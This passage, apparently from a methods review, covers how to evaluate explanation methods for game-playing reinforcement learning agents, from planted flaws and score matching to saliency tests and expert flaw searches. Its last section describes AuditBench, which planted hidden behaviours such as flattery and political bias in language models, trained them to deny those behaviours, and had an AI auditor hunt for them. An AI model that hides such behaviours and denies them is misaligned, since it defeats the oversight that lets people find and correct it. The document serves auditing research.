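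Even agents that differ only in their reward function can end up differing in skill as well as in goals. In the Ms. Pac-Man study with four goals, one agent received a reward at every step and another only once every 20 to 30 steps. Agents tend to learn more slowly from rare rewards, so these two may not have been equally skilled after the same 10 million training steps.

The rule can also conflict with the aim of matching scores. The blind Space Invaders agent needed 160 million game steps to come close to a normal score, compared with 50 million frames for an ordinary agent, so the two differed in experience as well as in sight. A sighted agent trained for as long would have shown whether longer training alone affects the pictures.

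### Checks on the finished agent

A setting records what the researchers intended, which may not match how the trained agent behaves, so they should test the agent before they write the answer key. For example, they can move a planted cue or count how many points the agent gets from each source.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend reward functions that do not overlap, but the important overlap is in the agents' behaviour. Researchers can measure it before the study by putting all the agents in the same situations and counting how often they choose the same action.

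Matching scores stops people from picking out a flawed agent by its lack of skill, but it takes many games to establish that two agents score the same. If scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each agent plays $n$ games, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If the Frogger agents' scores have a standard deviation of 15,000 points, as assumed earlier, each agent would need to play 450 games instead of ten to bring the standard error down to 1,000 points. Agents can play unattended, so the extra games would take little effort.

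Matching agents by average score isn't always enough. Viewers would soon notice the difference between an agent that scores 50 every time and one that alternates between 0 and 100, even though both average 50. Matching scores makes little sense for agents with different goals, because the game's score measures success for only some of them.

### Settings chosen in advance

If researchers adjust an explanation method's settings after seeing its output, a good result may depend on their knowing what the explanation should show.

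For the blind agent, Olson and colleagues doubled the weight $\lambda$ in their picture generator from its usual 50 to 100, so that the changes in the pictures would be easy to see. They also chose the alternative action differently for the two kinds of explanation. For generated pictures, they used the action that required the largest change in the generator's compressed space, because they thought the pictures would otherwise change too little. For real frames, they used the action with the closest match, because they thought the frames would otherwise look completely different from the original. Both decisions are sensible ways to show each method at its best, but a developer with an unfamiliar agent would not know which setting reveals the fault, so the results may be better than that developer could expect.

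A program selected the ten moments for each agent, based on how evenly the agent's probabilities were spread over its actions, so nobody could pick the most telling examples by hand.

Huber and colleagues also preregistered their 2023 Pac-Man study, meaning they published their plan in advance. They calculated that 28 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected from earlier experiments. They recruited 30 per group, but exclusions left too few in the group that used their new method, so a larger margin would have been safer.

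One good routine is to adjust the settings on a few practice agents, freeze those settings, and run the study on different agents. Researchers would then have to accept whatever the settings produce, as a developer would.

### More than one copy of each agent

Two agents trained with identical settings can learn different behaviors, because a neural network starts from random weights and chance early in training affects what the agent learns. The user studies in the table used one trained copy of each agent. Recruiting more participants makes the results more certain for that copy, but not for other agents with the same limitation.

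Suppose that people's success rate with an explanation varies from copy to copy with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If $n$ people are divided equally among $m$ copies, each person answers once, and the average success rate is $p$, the standard error of the result is approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $\tau$ at 10 percentage points and $p$ at 50%, showing 100 people the same copy gives a standard error of about 11 points. Using 1,000 people only reduces it to about 10, while dividing the original 100 among five copies reduces it to about 7. Training four more agents is usually cheaper than recruiting 900 more people.

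Reusing agents from an earlier study has a similar limit. Two different picture generators left the ship in place for the blind Space Invaders agent, but both results come from that one agent.

Choosing clips requires the same care, since one unusual clip can influence everyone who sees it. In the 2022 studies of reward bars, the researchers made ten sets of random clips for each motorway-driving agent and five for each Pac-Man agent, so that one unusually good or bad set could not determine the result.

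### Scrambling the network instead of asking people

When people fail in a user study, the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right but hard to read. Researchers can test a saliency map without users by damaging the agent's network in a known way and checking that the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test for image classifiers in 2018, and Huber and colleagues applied it to five kinds of saliency map for Atari agents.

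The test randomised the agent's network one additional layer at a time and compared each new map with the original, using 1,000 frames from each of four games. If a map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the agent learned. A program that outlined every object on the screen might look convincing to people, but it would fail this test because its maps would never change.

The maps need to be compared carefully because a single measure of similarity can miss a change. Huber and colleagues used three measures, and also compared each new map with an inverted copy of the original, because a map that has only swapped light for dark still contains the same pattern. Maps from a method called LIME barely changed by the measure that compares edges, but did change by the other two. The edges probably stayed similar because LIME divides each frame into the same patches every time, so the borders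 between patches stay in place even when their brightness changes.

The test is easy to pass. A program that coloured the screen by a meaningless formula based on the weights would pass, since new weights would give new colours. The test identifies methods that do not work at all, as Huber and colleagues put it, but it can't rank the others.

To rank them, they used a second test. It starts with the whole frame hidden and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those that the map marks as most important. If the map is right, the agent's estimate for its original action should recover quickly. The score is the area under the recovery curve, so higher is better. These are the results for Pac-Man, using the Q-value, for maps made by covering one patch of the frame after another with a solid colour:

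| Colour used to make the map | Score when the test hides pixels with black | Score when the test hides pixels with random values |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Grey | About the same as a random map | 2.98 |
| None (random map) | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The same method can therefore score far better than a random map or no better than one, depending on two colour choices. A test without people avoids the problem of confused participants, but its own settings can determine the result.

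Huber and colleagues also tried 4,918 combinations of map settings on ten frames and chose among those that produced a map within three seconds. They did this instead of adjusting the settings until a map looked reasonable, a common practice that favours maps that match people's expectations. They judged the combinations by the same uncovering test they later used to compare the methods, so the final scores show how well each method does when tuned for that test.

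### Are planted flaws too simple?

Designers tend to plant flaws they can describe in one sentence, such as "it cannot see its own ship", which can then serve as an option in a multiple-choice question. A flaw that arises by itself may be a mixture of small errors that matter only in combination, and may have no short description. Success with planted flaws could therefore exaggerate how useful an explanation would be to someone checking a real system.

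The usual reply is that researchers have a full list of the flaws they planted, which they lack for natural flaws, so they can count both the flaws people miss and the ones people imagine.

This reply justifies the method but does not remove the objection. An explanation that cannot reveal a simple flaw is unlikely to reveal a subtler one of the same kind, but an explanation that reveals the simple flaw may still miss the subtler one.

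### A search for flaws that nobody had planted

Researchers sometimes have a partial list of an agent's natural flaws to check explanations against. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe how five experts spent about four hours looking for faults in an agent that was probably better than most human players. The experts were three of the system's main developers and two designers of the agent.

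The game, Tug of War, has two lanes, and each player has a base in both. Every 30 seconds the players buy buildings, which produce troops that march towards the enemy. The agent uses a learned model to predict what will happen after each possible purchase and a learned value function to estimate its chance of winning from there. It looks two decisions ahead, considering 20 of its own actions and 10 enemy replies for the first decision, then 5 and 3 for the second. That makes 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 possible futures. The explanation is this tree of predictions, which the agent uses to choose its action, so it certainly matches the agent's reasoning.

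Nobody could read the whole tree for every decision. The experts collected 13 games that the agent had lost and looked mainly at moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped sharply. They found several kinds of error:

- The agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules make impossible.
- It expected enemy troops of a type that the enemy had no building to produce.
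- It predicted different numbers of troops in one lane after purchases that affected only the other lane.
- It predicted that its base would be destroyed, which ends the game, and then gave itself some chance of winning on the next turn.
- It expected to destroy the top base after one series of actions and the bottom base after an almost identical series.

The rules of the game confirm the first four errors. The fifth rests on common sense and is less certain, because a small difference might occasionally decide which base falls. Lam and colleagues also wrote a script to search six lost games for predictions of rising health. In four of them, the agent made this error in its last decision before losing, sometimes by more than 10%. They did not run the script on games the agent won, so it is unclear whether the error contributes to losing.

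The study shows that an explanation can expose flaws that nobody planted. The study cannot show what share of the flaws the experts found, or how many they would have found without the tree. Two teams working separately could provide a rough estimate of the total. If one team finds eight flaws and the other finds six, with four in common, the second team has found half of the first team's list. Its six flaws are then perhaps half of the total, which would be 12. This estimate is probably too low, since both teams will tend to find the obvious flaws.

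The approach also depends on predictions that people can check. Most of the agents in the table choose actions directly, without explicitly predicting the next situation, so people can't similarly use the rules of the game to catch their errors.

### Failures caused by a changed environment

Another way to get a known correct explanation is to change the trained agent's surroundings without changing the agent. For *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, researchers trained agents to make coffee from odd ingredients in a small grid world with a fixed layout. They deliberately let the agents depend on this layout so heavily that any change would cause trouble. Then they moved, removed or blocked an object and recorded what happened.

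Seventy people watched these failures and tried to work out what had changed. They chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot, showing how the world should have looked for the agent to act correctly.

| What the researchers changed | Correct without the pictures (33 people) | Correct with the pictures (37 people) |
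|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 33% | 86% |
| Removed an essential object | 42% | 84% |
| Blocked an essential object | 27% | 62% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 3% | 27% |

The last row is the most relevant to the objection because its agent had come to rely on an object that the recipe did not require, much as an agent might pick up an unintended shortcut in ordinary training. The pictures helped there too, but nearly three-quarters of the people who saw them still answered incorrectly.

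The task also suited the explanation. The pictures came from a model that had learned the original layout, so people could sometimes find the answer by comparing a picture with the snapshot next to it. One of the four snapshots also always showed the moment the agent left the best route. The researchers could identify that moment because they had arranged the failure, but someone investigating a real failure might not know where to look.

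### Language models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as constant flattery or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each copy one behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the copy not to admit to the behaviour. These combinations produced 56 models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another language model write varied passages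 for the examined model to continue.

These results strengthen the objection, because success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% with the hardest, which had learned from conversations. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool that finds a planted flaw may therefore miss the same flaw when it is planted another way, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours which emerge more diffusely may be harder still to find. They also adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those models' behaviours in their results, which may make some tools look better than they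 are. The original Llama also had quirks, so an investigator could find a real flaw that nobody had planted and receive no credit for it.
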